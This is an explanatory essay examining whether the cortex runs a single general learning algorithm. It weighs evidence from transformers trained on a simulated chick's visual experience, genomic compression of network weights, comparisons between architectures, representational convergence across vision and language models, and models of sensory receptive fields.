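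### Transformers raised like newborn chicks

Researchers can control everything a chick sees, which they can't do with a human baby. In earlier experiments, Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a box with two screens. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual shape that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar shape from a new angle and the other showed an unfamiliar shape. The chicks spent more time near the familiar shape at all 11 new angles. Recognizing it was difficult because two views of the same shape could differ more than the two shapes did when seen from the same angle.

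Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the box in a video game engine. A simulated chick moved around in it and recorded 80,000 small images, at 10 per second. They then trained Vision Transformers on these images without labels. The only teaching signal was time: whatever the chick sees within 300 milliseconds probably belongs together. For image *t*, whose vector in the network is *z<sub>t</sub>*, training minimises

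$$\ell_t = -\log \frac{e^{s(z_t,\,z_{t+1})/\tau} + e^{s(z_t,\,z_{t+2})/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{s(z_t,\,z_k)/\tau}}$$

where *s* measures how similar two vectors are and τ is 0.5. Suppose there are four other images. If the network finds all of them equally similar to image *t*, the penalty is 0.69. If the similarity is 0.8 for the next two images and 0.2 for the others, the penalty falls to 0.26. Nothing in the formula refers to objects or space.

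Transformers of every size matched or outperformed the chicks, though the smallest scored lower than the others. Larger versions didn't need more images than medium-sized ones. A different Vision Transformer, which learned by filling in hidden parts of the video, also matched the chicks. Convolutional networks with the time-based objective scored 7.3% higher than the first transformer and 19.6% higher than the second, so their bias still helped here.

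These 80,000 images amount to a little over two hours of a chick's visual experience, but the transformer went through them 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations. At 430,000 images a day, a chick sees about 3 million in its first week. The totals are roughly comparable, and the estimate is too crude to show whether the transformer learned faster than the chick.

The test was easier for the transformers than for the chicks, which were given no labels. To get an answer from the transformers, Pandey and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 11,000 labelled images of both shapes, usually from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, and tested it on the twelfth. The transformers still did as well as the chicks when the classifier had labels for only one range of angles, and they did better than chance with no labels. The transformers also did not control where the simulated chick looked,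 whereas real chicks choose for themselves.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about the cortex because birds don't have a neocortex, although Pandey and colleagues reply that bird brains contain similar cells and circuits. Even so, the experiment shows that a general learner *could* do what the chick does, given what the chick sees, but the chick may use a more specialized method. The result is the kind of evidence *G* needs, but it covers only one fairly basic skill.

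### Evolution as pretraining

Another reply is that brains have had enormous amounts of data too, through evolution. On this view, a newborn's brain resembles a pretrained network, and childhood is the last, short stage of training.

Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms. Colts walk within hours of birth, and deer mice dig burrows like those of their biological parents even when raised by foster mothers of another species. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth and another at 50%, the first will outcompete the second unless the second ends up better at something. Learning is an advantage when conditions change too fast for evolution to keep up. Zador accepts that humans are unusual in spending more time learning than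 perhaps any other animal.

But the genome cannot store a trained brain. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) estimate that the human genome can store about 10<sup>9</sup> bits, while a list of the connections in the cortex would take at least 10<sup>15</sup>. The genome can therefore carry only compressed rules for wiring the brain, and the team tested how much skill such rules can encode.

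They used a large network for the task and a small one as its "genome". Every unit in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two units and returns the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network for a while, trained the small one to reproduce its weights, and then used the small one to generate all new weights for the large one. For handwritten digits, they repeated this cycle 500 times.

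| Task | Compression | Accuracy at "birth" | Accuracy after normal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

A few wiring rules can encode a good deal of skill. In a video game, compressing a network's wiring by a factor of about 3,500 preserved nearly all of its skill. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports similar advantages for recurrent networks on two other tasks.

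The "born" networks had a head start but did not learn any faster. In the experiment with photographs, they improved along the same curve as networks with random weights but started further up. What they inherited helped only with suitable tasks. A network born to read digits was slower than a random one at learning to recognize clothes. Passing on only the first layers of the photograph network sped up learning to read house numbers, but passing on the last layers slowed it down.

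These networks are still far from a brain, where the genome would have to compress the cortex by a factor of up to a million. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the smallest possible "genome" in their method grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks may compress better. But they have not shown this near the scale of the cortex. They also acknowledge that their method feeds what each generation has learned back into the genome, which biological evolution can't do directly.

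Defenders of cortical uniformity weaken their own case if they use this reply. If the genome supplies the visual cortex with weights for seeing and the language areas with weights for grammar, the cortex doesn't learn from scratch, and we no longer need a general learner to explain how its areas came to do such different jobs. The reply also doesn't cover reading or driving, which evolution cannot have trained anyone to do.

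Byrnes rejects evolutionary pretraining for the cortex. He accepts that animals have complicated innate behaviour but places it in the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he thinks do not learn from scratch. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects birds overhead and connects directly to a circuit for running away. Zador also cites mice's innate fear of approaching shapes, but as evidence about brains in general. Byrnes complains that Zador never considers whether the cortex might differ sharply from the brainstem in this respect. The complaint is fair, because a spider can hunt from birth without a cortex.

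Babies are a harder case, since they can tell faces apart soon after birth. Byrnes asks whether such findings are reliable, which part of the brain is responsible and whether the baby has had time to learn. By three months, a baby has been awake for about 4 million seconds. He cites a 2023 review by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who conclude that the cortex doesn't control a newborn's movements and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond.

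Byrnes also points to the wiring in many areas of the cortex, where small neurons in an input layer seem to mix incoming signals in many different combinations. He thinks the fine details of this mixing are random. If so, evolution can't set useful weights in the next layer in advance, because the neuron that carries a given combination varies between individuals. The best evidence for the randomness comes from genetically identical fruit flies, which have different connections. Byrnes says he is not sure the mixing is also random in vertebrates.

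### A better algorithm in the brain

If Byrnes is right that evolution has not filled the cortex with skills, something else must explain why a child needs so much less data than a language model. The obvious explanation is that the cortex runs a better general learning algorithm than gradient descent on a transformer. Zador describes a version of this view, which he attributes to LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton among others, in which children learn mainly from large amounts of unlabelled sensory data. He sees no theoretical reason to rule out such a powerful algorithm, although every learner must favour some patterns over others. But he doubts that it could be the whole explanation, because many animals have so little time to learn.

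The history of the Vision Transformer and BabyLM makes this explanation more plausible. In both cases, researchers got much better results from the same amount of data by changing the method, so the amount of data a system needs can fall as methods improve.

However, the reply is circular when used to support cortical uniformity, because calling the cortex a general learner that needs only a childhood's data means assuming both *G* and uniformity. The speed at which children learn can't show whether the cortex is uniform, since a cortex with several specialized algorithms might learn just as fast, or faster.

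Experiments with machines can avoid this circularity, but the ones so far cover only parts of *G*. The BabyLM models learn from text alone. The chick experiment used an objective based on time and tested only vision, and Vong's network needed transcripts. None of them learned to move. A single learning method that acquired vision, speech and movement from one child's experience would be much better evidence, provided it needed no more changes between the three than the hypothesis allows between areas of the cortex.

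## Does the generality lie in the algorithm or in the data?

Perhaps the transformer can learn from text, pictures, sound and movement because these signals have a lot in common. If so, many other designs might learn from all of them too, and the transformer would be less remarkable than it looks. Its success would be better evidence about the world that produces the signals than about the algorithm the cortex runs.

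### Why no learner is best at everything

In 1996 David Wolpert proved a "no-free-lunch" theorem about learning. Every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right on average across all possible yes-or-no problems, if each problem counts equally.

Suppose two learners have seen the digits 1, 0, 1, 0 and must guess the next two. One continues the pattern and guesses 1, 0. The other does the opposite and guesses 0, 1.

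| Next two digits | Correct guesses by the first learner | Correct guesses by the second learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Both get half the digits right, as would any other learner. People often cite the theorem as proof that each kind of problem needs its own specialized learner, which would support the view that the cortex runs many algorithms.

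But the result depends on counting all problems equally. Suppose the pattern continues 70% of the time and each of the other three outcomes happens 10% of the time. Then the first learner gets 80% of the digits right and the second gets 20%. In the same way, one learner can do well at vision, hearing and language if the same sort of pattern is common in all three.

### A shared preference for simple patterns

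Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* that real problems do share such patterns. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. A very short program can print a million alternating ones and zeros, but a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the full list. Of all strings of a given length, fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Nearly all of the possible problems that Wolpert's theorem averages over are therefore noise, from which nobody could learn anything.

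Real data are different, and compressing them with a trained network can show this. If a network gives the correct label a probability *p*, storing that label takes about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. With *p* = 0.9, 10,000 yes-or-no labels take about 1,520 bits instead of 10,000. The total must also include the network's description, but Goldblum and colleagues still saved a lot of space on most of the tables and picture collections they tried.

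They then trained a small convolutional network, a type designed for images, on data that had nothing to do with images. They turned each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays into a small picture, with one pixel for each column. Neighbouring pixels had no special connection, so the network's bias towards local patterns was no help. The network still learned to predict the labels well.

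To explain this, Goldblum and colleagues used a mathematical guarantee that depends only on how simple the trained network is. With probability 1 − δ,

$$\text{error on new cases} \le \text{error in training} + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where *K* is the length in bits of the compressed network and *n* is the number of training examples. With 100,000 examples and 99% confidence, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits can do at most 6 percentage points worse on new cases than in training. For a network of 50,000 bits the limit is 42 points, which is nearly useless. On the tables, the guaranteed error was close to the actual error, so simplicity alone could account for most of the network's success.

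Part of the preference for simplicity exists before training. Goldblum and colleagues generated sequences of ten binary symbols using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with random weights. Repetitive sequences came up far more often than they would in coin tosses, and GPT-2 models trained on text produced them even more often.

This explanation of why one network can learn such different things is plausible but incomplete. Repetition is a very basic kind of simplicity, and recognizing a cat takes much more than a preference for it. The experiment with tables shows only that an image network does well on data where methods based on decision trees long did better. A general preference for simple patterns may be enough to learn from many kinds of data, but a more specific bias still makes learning faster.

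Goldblum and colleagues reply that one learner can have both advantages. They combined the predictions of a small convolutional network and a Vision Transformer, with a penalty for relying on the transformer. The combination did well on small and large image datasets, so nobody had to choose between the networks in advance.

### Other designs that do as well

If many kinds of network prefer simple patterns, the transformer should have rivals. In vision, convolutional networks caught up once engineers modernized them. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, which uses no attention and competes well with the best vision transformers of its time. The DeepMind study mentioned in the last section, *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023), showed that convolutional networks also keep up when data are plentiful. Its best network reached 90.4%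 accuracy on ImageNet.

Even simpler designs work. In 2021 Ilya Tolstikhin and colleagues at Google published MLP-Mixer, which combines information from image patches using learned weights that are the same for every picture. After training on hundreds of millions of pictures, its accuracy on ImageNet was within a percentage point of the Vision Transformer's. In 2023 Gregor Bachmann and colleagues enlarged plain networks like the digit network in the first section and trained them on millions of pictures. They recognized well over 90% of small photographs of ten kinds of object but were still far behind on ImageNet.

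Different designs can also share a weakness. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested networks on objects drawn as scattered fragments. Among models trained only on the standard ImageNet collection, convolutional networks got 32.49% right and vision transformers 31.24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In language, most of the transformer's rivals are modern recurrent networks. RWKV processes many positions at once during training, like a transformer, but writes text one step at a time using a fixed-size memory. In Mamba, the current input affects what the network keeps in its memory. xLSTM is an update of the LSTM, which was long the standard recurrent network. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes xLSTM as competitive with both transformers and Mamba at predicting text.

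Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared xLSTM with transformers of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and found that xLSTM predicted text more accurately for the same amount of computing. The team includes some of xLSTM's designers, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026) remarks that the largest transformers still match or beat Mamba and RWKV on broad tests. But its examples include commercial models with undisclosed designs, such as GPT-4o, which can't show which architecture is better.

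Nvidia made a fairer comparison in 2024, when Roger Waleffe and colleagues trained a transformer and a Mamba-2 model, each with 8 billion parameters, on the same text. Mamba-2 did as well or better on many tests but was worse at copying from the prompt, such as when looking up a number in a phone book. A transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, so it can go back to the exact digits, whereas Mamba must fit the whole phone book into a fixed amount of memory. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) looks for further causes of this failure, using phone books of 150 and 400 entries. A hybrid that added a few attention layers to Mamba-2 beat Nvidia's transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average.

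Other differences between architectures remain in vision. In tests on medical scans, *nnFoundation* (2026) found that convolutional networks and transformers had different strengths, depending on whether a task needed local detail or the whole scan. Making the models larger helped the transformers much more than the convolutional networks. In *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026), more pretraining or sharper images generally helped Vision Transformers answer questions about pictures, but did not reliably help a network with Mamba layers. That comparison changed several things at once, so it is weak evidence about architecture.

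These differences depend more on what a task demands, such as exact recall or attention to fine detail, than on whether the input is sight, sound or text. They give little reason to expect different algorithms for hearing and touch, but would give more reason to expect a separate one for planning if planning needs a different kind of memory.

### The dispute over frozen transformers

A network's general ability might also come from the weights it has learned. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, tested this with GPT-2, which had learned only from text. They froze its attention and feed-forward weights, then trained the input and output layers, the position codes and some parameters that rescale the vectors. The trained parts made up less than 0.1% of its 124 million parameters.

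Lu and colleagues then tested the frozen model on computing nested operations on lists of numbers, recognizing digits and photographs, and predicting the shape of proteins. They reported that it did about as well as transformers trained fully on each task, and suggested that attention learned from language is useful for almost any sequence.

Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of the tests. Lu and colleagues had used a single learning rate, 0.001, for nearly all their tasks. At slightly higher rates, the performance of fully trained transformers collapses. Rothermel and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and used the best one for each network. They also corrected the software for the list task, which had cut off long lists and left out the closing brackets. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, that each group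 reported, with Lu and colleagues' figures first.

| Network | List operations | Digits | Photographs | Grey photographs, one pixel per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 34.3 / 38.9 | 91.7 / 98.0 | 61.7 / 61.8 | 36.1 / 44.2 |
| Frozen, weights from text | 38.4 / 46.1 | 98.0 / 98.5 | 68.2 / 66.3 | 38.6 / 54.7 |
| Fully trained from random weights | 38 / 57.6 | 99.1 / 98.7 | 70.3 / 77.8 | 42 / 62.0 |
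| Fully trained from text weights | – / 56.3 | – / 99.0 | – / 77.7 | – / 67.8 |

In the original study, a larger, 36-layer frozen model got 72.1% on the photographs. It beat a fully trained model that had only three layers because training was unstable in bigger ones. With better tuning, the fully trained model scored 11.5 points higher than the frozen one on both list operations and photographs. The study's main claim therefore failed, largely because of one hyperparameter. Small differences between architectures may also come from tuning.

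The weaker claim still holds. In both studies, a frozen network did better with weights from text than with random ones, so some of what a network learns from language is useful for pictures. How much carries over depends on the data. Lu and colleagues also froze a Vision Transformer trained on images. It scored 72.5% on photographs, against 68.2% for the frozen language model, but only 7.5% on proteins, where the language model scored 12.7% and random weights 9.3%. Lu and colleagues suggest that proteins resemble language because both consist of distinct units with something like a grammar.

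The architecture contributes something before any learning. A frozen transformer with random attention classified nearly 62% of the photographs correctly, where guessing gets 10%, while a frozen random LSTM got 34.4%. But a fully trained LSTM got 73.6%, slightly more than the transformers in the same study. When each pixel was a separate token, though, the LSTM got 11.7%, barely better than guessing.

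### Do networks for different modalities end up alike?

If the generality lies in the data, networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text might come to represent the world in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they do, and that the similarity grows as the networks become larger and more capable. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. Pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same things, and the hypothesis is that networks converge on a shared statistical model of those things.

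Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then scored the pair of models by the fraction of the ten that matched. Chance gives a score of about 0.01. Better language models had higher scores, but the highest was only 0.16. The team leaves open whether this means strong agreement with some noise or mostly disagreement.

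They also explain why networks might converge. Some networks learn to give two things similar vectors if they occur together more often than chance. For things *a* and *b*, the similarity approaches, up to a constant,

$$K(a,b) = \ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If rain and umbrellas each appear in 10% of scenes, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they actually appear together in 5%, five times as often, *K* is ln 5, or about 1.61. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, things would occur together equally often in pictures and in text, so both networks would learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and descriptions don't correspond so neatly, and that robotics has not yet shown the same convergence.

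Critics have questioned both the measurements and their meaning. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić point out that some similarity measures rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks also have more chances of a lucky match when researchers report the best match between any two layers. Gröger and colleagues estimated these effects by shuffling which captions went with which pictures. After they corrected for the effects, the trend in overall similarity largely disappeared, but the networks still agreed on which items are close neighbours.

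Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even these neighbours are very close. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, the ten nearest to a given picture may not resemble it much. When the team searched 15 million pictures and captions, the score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Vision and language models agree on broad categories but organize the details differently. A vision model might match a car with others in the same pose, while a language model might match it with others of the same make. Recent language models that reason better also do not match vision models more closely, although the earlier trend would predict that they should.

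The measurements are disputed. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, linked all the items in each model's representation by the shortest possible set of connections. More capable models increasingly agreed on these connections too, though much less on exact distances. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the shared connections join nearest neighbours, so this is a weak test of overall structure. They also argue that at least part of the fall occurred because Koepke's larger collection made the test stricter, and that Gröger's correction can remove a genuine trend. They consider overall convergence an open question.

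Agreement on broad categories is well supported, but it may arise simply because captions describe pictures and the networks learned from overlapping parts of the internet. In 2025 Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found that how closely two networks match depends partly on how much information their modalities share. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the match may be spurious correlation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks come to match but argues that a Platonic explanation is unnecessary.

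Different algorithms can also produce similar representations. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares a transformer, an LSTM, Mamba-2 and another modern recurrent network, all trained under shared conditions, and reports that different language models learn similar representations of numbers. Two areas of the cortex could likewise represent the same things in similar ways while running different algorithms.

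### If general learners are common

Many designs can learn from many kinds of signal, so evolution did not need unusual luck to find a general learner. That removes one reason to doubt that the cortex has one. But if general learners are common, they would exist whether or not the cortex is specialized. This is close to the case in the earlier Bayesian calculation where AI's success raises the probability of uniformity only from 0.30 to 0.32. AI's success also doesn't show which general learner the cortex would use, since attention, convolution and recurrence all work.

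A better argument for uniformity doesn't depend on the transformer being special. If no design has a large advantage for any one sense, a new algorithm for each area would have brought little benefit, and copying one was probably easier. The argument's weak point is that most of these comparisons used plentiful data. The Vision Transformer's early results showed that the right inductive bias can matter a great deal when there is less data, and many animals have little time to learn.

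These designs are also less varied than they seem, because nearly all of them learn by gradient descent through many layers. If that shared method is what makes them general, as it may be, then the success of so many architectures shows only that general learners are common among systems that can learn this way. The cortex probably can't carry out backpropagation, the standard procedure for such learning, exactly. It would need a substitute that works about as well, and neuroscientists have not yet established that it has one.

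## Do networks of one design come to resemble different cortical areas?

Neuroscientists can test whether the cortex runs one algorithm even though they don't know exactly how its neurons adjust their synapses. They give one learning algorithm the kinds of signal that reach the eye, the ear or the skin, then compare what it learns with recordings from the matching areas of the cortex. If all areas run the same algorithm, a good model of it should reproduce the responses recorded in each area.

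Many of these comparisons use receptive fields. A receptive field is the pattern of input that makes a neuron, or a unit in a model, respond. In the primary visual cortex, this pattern is often an edge at a particular place and angle. In the primary auditory cortex, it is typically a change in loudness within a band of frequencies, and in the cortex that serves touch, it may be pressure on a small area of one finger.

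### Five algorithms and three senses

Saxe, Bhand, Andrew Ng and colleagues (2011), in *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, made the comparison for sight, hearing and touch. For each sense, they imitated the sense organ and then "whitened" its signals, which removes simple correlations such as the similar brightness of neighbouring pixels. Whitening was a crude stand-in for the processing between the sense organ and the cortex. They then used a learning algorithm to find patterns in the whitened signals without labels.

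The team tried five algorithms:

- independent component analysis, which splits a signal into parts that vary independently;
- sparse coding, which describes each input with as few active units as possible;
- a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns by backpropagation to reproduce its input;
- a restricted Boltzmann machine, which learns how probable different inputs are;
- K-means, which sorts inputs into clusters.

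All five lead to sparse representations, in which only a few units respond strongly to any one input.

The pictures came from ten greyscale photographs of outdoor scenes, and the sounds were a mixture of speech and natural noises. For touch, volunteers in blue latex gloves grasped objects dusted with white powder, using each type of grip as often as macaques do in near-natural conditions. The team then photographed the gloves to see where the powder had rubbed off on them. They recorded 1,248 grasps, each of which took about four minutes.

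| Sense | Cortex used for comparison | What the algorithms reproduced | What they missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | Primary visual cortex of macaques | Small edge detectors with realistic proportions and sharpness of tuning | How fine a pattern cells prefer; "blob" fields with a single responsive spot; some of the variety in shape |
| Hearing | Primary auditory cortex, mainly of cats | Wider frequency bands at higher pitches; a similar mix of preferences for rising and falling tones | Timing: the cells prefer loudness changes at intermediate speeds, the model units slow ones |
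| Touch | Primary touch cortex of macaques | Fields on a single finger, larger ones on the palm; the balance between excitation and inhibition | Timing, which the photographs could not record |

Principal component analysis failed this test, typically producing touch fields that spread over several fingers. It finds the directions in which the input varies most and does not favor sparse representations.

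Saxe and colleagues also tested whether abnormal input would change the algorithms in the same way that it changes animals' cortex. Other researchers had fitted three-week-old kittens with goggles that let through little except edges at one angle, and far more cells than normal in the kittens' visual cortex came to prefer that angle. Rats raised with a pulsing tone had more of their auditory cortex devoted to its frequency. In monkeys with two fingers surgically joined, many cells came to respond to touch on both.

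The team filtered the photographs as the goggles would have, added a tone to the sounds, and recorded 782 more grasps with two fingers of the glove joined together. All five algorithms changed in the same direction as the animals. The only clear discrepancy was a gap in the touch fields along the seam between the joined fingers, where the powder rarely reached a crease in the glove.

These rearing experiments are the strongest part of the study. If the genome supplied finished receptive fields, we would not expect rearing to change them, let alone in the same ways that a learning algorithm does. But the experiments don't show that the cortex starts without useful content, because experience could also reshape fields that were already there.

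### How much did the fit depend on tuning?

Saxe and colleagues trained about 60,000 models with different settings, and reported the settings that best matched the recordings for each algorithm in each sense. Among so many models, some might match by luck, so they also took the settings that worked best for one sense and used them for the other two. The match got slightly worse, but the algorithms succeeded and failed on the same properties as before, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. Tuning the settings separately for each sense is therefore acceptable, since they may differ between areas of a uniform cortex.

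Another reason for caution about the visual result is that the team picked algorithms already known to learn edge detectors from natural pictures, so hearing and touch were the real test.

Saxe and colleagues claim only that, in principle, a similar learning process could operate throughout the primary sensory areas. They did not model language, planning or movement. In his 2015 essay, Cannell called their study "a computational proof of the one-learning-algorithm hypothesis", which is much too strong.

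More importantly, all five algorithms did about equally well. If the visual cortex used sparse coding, the auditory cortex independent component analysis and the touch cortex K-means, these recordings would look much the same as if all three areas used one algorithm. Suppose the probability of such a match is 0.9 if the cortex is uniform and 0.8 if each sense has a different sparse algorithm. The match would then raise a prior probability of 0.30 for uniformity only to about 0.33.

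### Why different rules learn the same thing

Brito and Gerstner (2016) explain this in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*. A Hebbian rule changes a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on both sides of it. They show that sparse coding, independent component analysis and several models of real synapses all amount to

$$\Delta w_i \propto x_i\, f(u), \qquad u = \sum_j w_j x_j$$

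where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the activity of input *i*, *w<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of its synapse and *u* is the neuron's total input. The models differ only in the curve *f*, which combines how strongly the neuron fires with how its firing changes the synapse. This rule moves the weights towards whatever pattern gives the highest average of *F*(*u*), where *F* is the integral of *f*.

Two receptive fields, A and B, can both give an average *u*² of 1. With field A, *u* is 1 for half of all pictures and −1 for the rest. With field B, *u* is 0 for eight pictures out of nine, and 3 or −3 for the ninth.

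| Curve *f*(*u*) | *F*(*u*) | Average for field A | Average for field B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | *u*²/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *u*³ | *u*⁴/4 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

The straight line favours neither field, whereas the cubic curve strongly favours B. In natural scenes, edge detectors behave like B, responding weakly to most patches and strongly to a few. Seven of the ten curves that Brito and Gerstner tried produced edge detectors. They also compared five of the curves on speech and on a model of the second visual area, and all five favoured the same receptive fields.

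The shape of the receptive fields depended more on the number of neurons and how the input was prepared than on the curve. When Brito and Gerstner whitened the pictures only roughly, small networks learned broad patterns that covered most of the patch, rather than learning edges. Two areas with the same learning rule could therefore look different because their signals are processed differently before they reach the cortex.

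So receptive fields alone aren't enough to identify the learning rule, but they narrow it down to a family. That helps the case for uniformity a little, because two areas that differed only in the curve *f* would still meet Byrnes's standard. The rule also needs only the activity of the two neurons a synapse connects, so a first stage of processing can learn realistic receptive fields without backpropagation. Explaining how a deep hierarchy of areas could learn together is much harder.

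### Predicting the next moment

Timing turned out to be a better way to tell models apart. Singer, Teramoto and colleagues (2018), in *Sensory cortex is optimized for prediction of future input*, trained small networks of one design to predict what comes next in films of animals or in recordings of natural sounds. For film, a network received seven frames, or 280 milliseconds, and predicted the next one. For sound, it received 200 milliseconds and predicted the following 15. Training minimised the prediction error plus a penalty on connections:

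$$E = \text{mean}\left[(\text{predicted} - \text{actual})^2\right] + \lambda \sum |w|$$

The penalty, whose size λ is a hyperparameter, pushes the network to make its predictions with few connections.

The team compared the results with their own recordings of 114 neurons in ferret auditory cortex and with published recordings from visual cortex. Real neurons in both areas are most sensitive to what has just happened. Those in auditory cortex are also typically excited by a brief stretch of sound and inhibited by a longer stretch slightly before it. The predictive networks developed both features, and the visual ones also developed the blob-like fields that Saxe's algorithms had not produced. A sparse coding model trained on the same films and sounds reproduced neither the timing nor the blob-like fields.

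Singer and colleagues also handled tuning better, choosing λ and the number of units by how well the network predicted rather than by how closely it matched the brain. Across 55 combinations of settings for sound, networks that predicted better also tended to have more realistic receptive fields, with a squared correlation of 0.8.

This is better evidence for a shared principle than the 2011 study, because one objective passed a test in two senses and a rival objective failed it. But it is evidence about what the two areas learn to do, and little evidence about how their synapses learn it. The later work has covered only vision. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* extends the idea to a series of visual areas, including one for motion, and *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex* applies it to the connections between neurons in a single area.

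### Specialised regions from a general learner

Beyond the primary areas, the cortex contains regions that respond mainly to faces, speech or music. Networks can develop similar divisions through training, so these regions do not necessarily run specialised algorithms.

In 2018 Alexander Kell and colleagues trained a 12-layer network to recognize spoken words and musical genres, which it did about as well as people. They used its activity to predict brain scans of people listening to sounds. According to *Human EEG and Recurrent Neural Networks Exhibit Common Temporal Dynamics*, the early layers best predicted the primary auditory cortex, while middle and later layers predicted the areas around it. The early layers served both tasks, and the network then split into one branch for speech and one for music. Kell's team chose where to split it by experiment, so training alone did not produce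 the split. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* repeated the comparison with many more models. In most of the trained models, layers matched cortical areas in a similar order, and models with random or scrambled weights consistently made worse predictions.

Katharina Dobs and colleagues found a clearer case of spontaneous specialisation in 2022. They trained two convolutional networks with the same architecture, one on faces and one on objects. According to *A tale of two lexica*, each did worse on the other's task than the network trained for it. The team then trained a single network on both tasks. It did about as well as the two separate networks, and some of its units became important mainly for faces and others mainly for objects. Disabling the units most important for faces damaged face recognition far more than object recognition. The architecture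 and learning rule did not separate the two tasks, so a face region in the cortex doesn't require a special algorithm for faces.

Specialised responses can also arise without learning. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, found units that preferred faces in a convolutional network with randomly shuffled weights. This offers another possible explanation of why newborns respond to faces, since a wiring plan might favour faces without the genome storing a picture of one. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* reports that an untrained network already resembled the visual system to some degree, but that its layers matched the order of visual areas only after training.

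The cortex also arranges its specialised cells in maps, with similar cells close together. Ordinary artificial networks have no such arrangement. In 2025 Mayukh Deb and colleagues published TopoNets, a set of convolutional networks and transformers for vision and language. They laid out each layer's units on an imaginary sheet and added a term to the training objective that favours similar weights in neighbouring units. The networks lost little accuracy and developed clusters that resemble maps in both visual and language cortex. One rule for arranging units can therefore work for both vision and language, although the maps appeared because the training objective encouraged them.

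### Hundreds of models and the scanner

Larger studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 630 AI models with scans of people looking at photographs. The 594 vision models received the photographs, and the 36 language models received captions. Models that did better on standard tests tended to match the brain better, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models.

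These numbers measure how closely the match follows a model's ability, not how good the match is. The matches themselves were weak, below about 0.25 for language models and 0.1 for vision models on a scale where 1 is perfect. Nobody in the scanner was reading or listening, and the 2026 conference version of the study warns that its language result reflects the meaning of what people saw. The result therefore doesn't show that language models process sentences as the language areas do.

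At equal accuracy, transformers matched the brain only slightly better than convolutional networks. Gröger and colleagues found that network size alone can raise similarity scores, so size may also explain some of the trend.

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) had more control over the causes of a match. For *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, they trained vision transformers of one design from scratch while varying their size, the amount of training and the type of picture. Besides fMRI, they used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields and shows rapid changes. For each network, they fitted a matrix *W* that turns the network's activity *X* into the brain's activity *Y* for the same pictures:

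$$\min_W \; \lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity for pictures that they had not used to fit *W*.

Training raised the average correlation from 0.03 to 0.09, and the best spot in the visual cortex reached 0.45. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about 20% of the variation in activity, and one of 0.09 accounts for less than 1%. Even a perfect model would fall well short of 100%, because brain scans are noisy.

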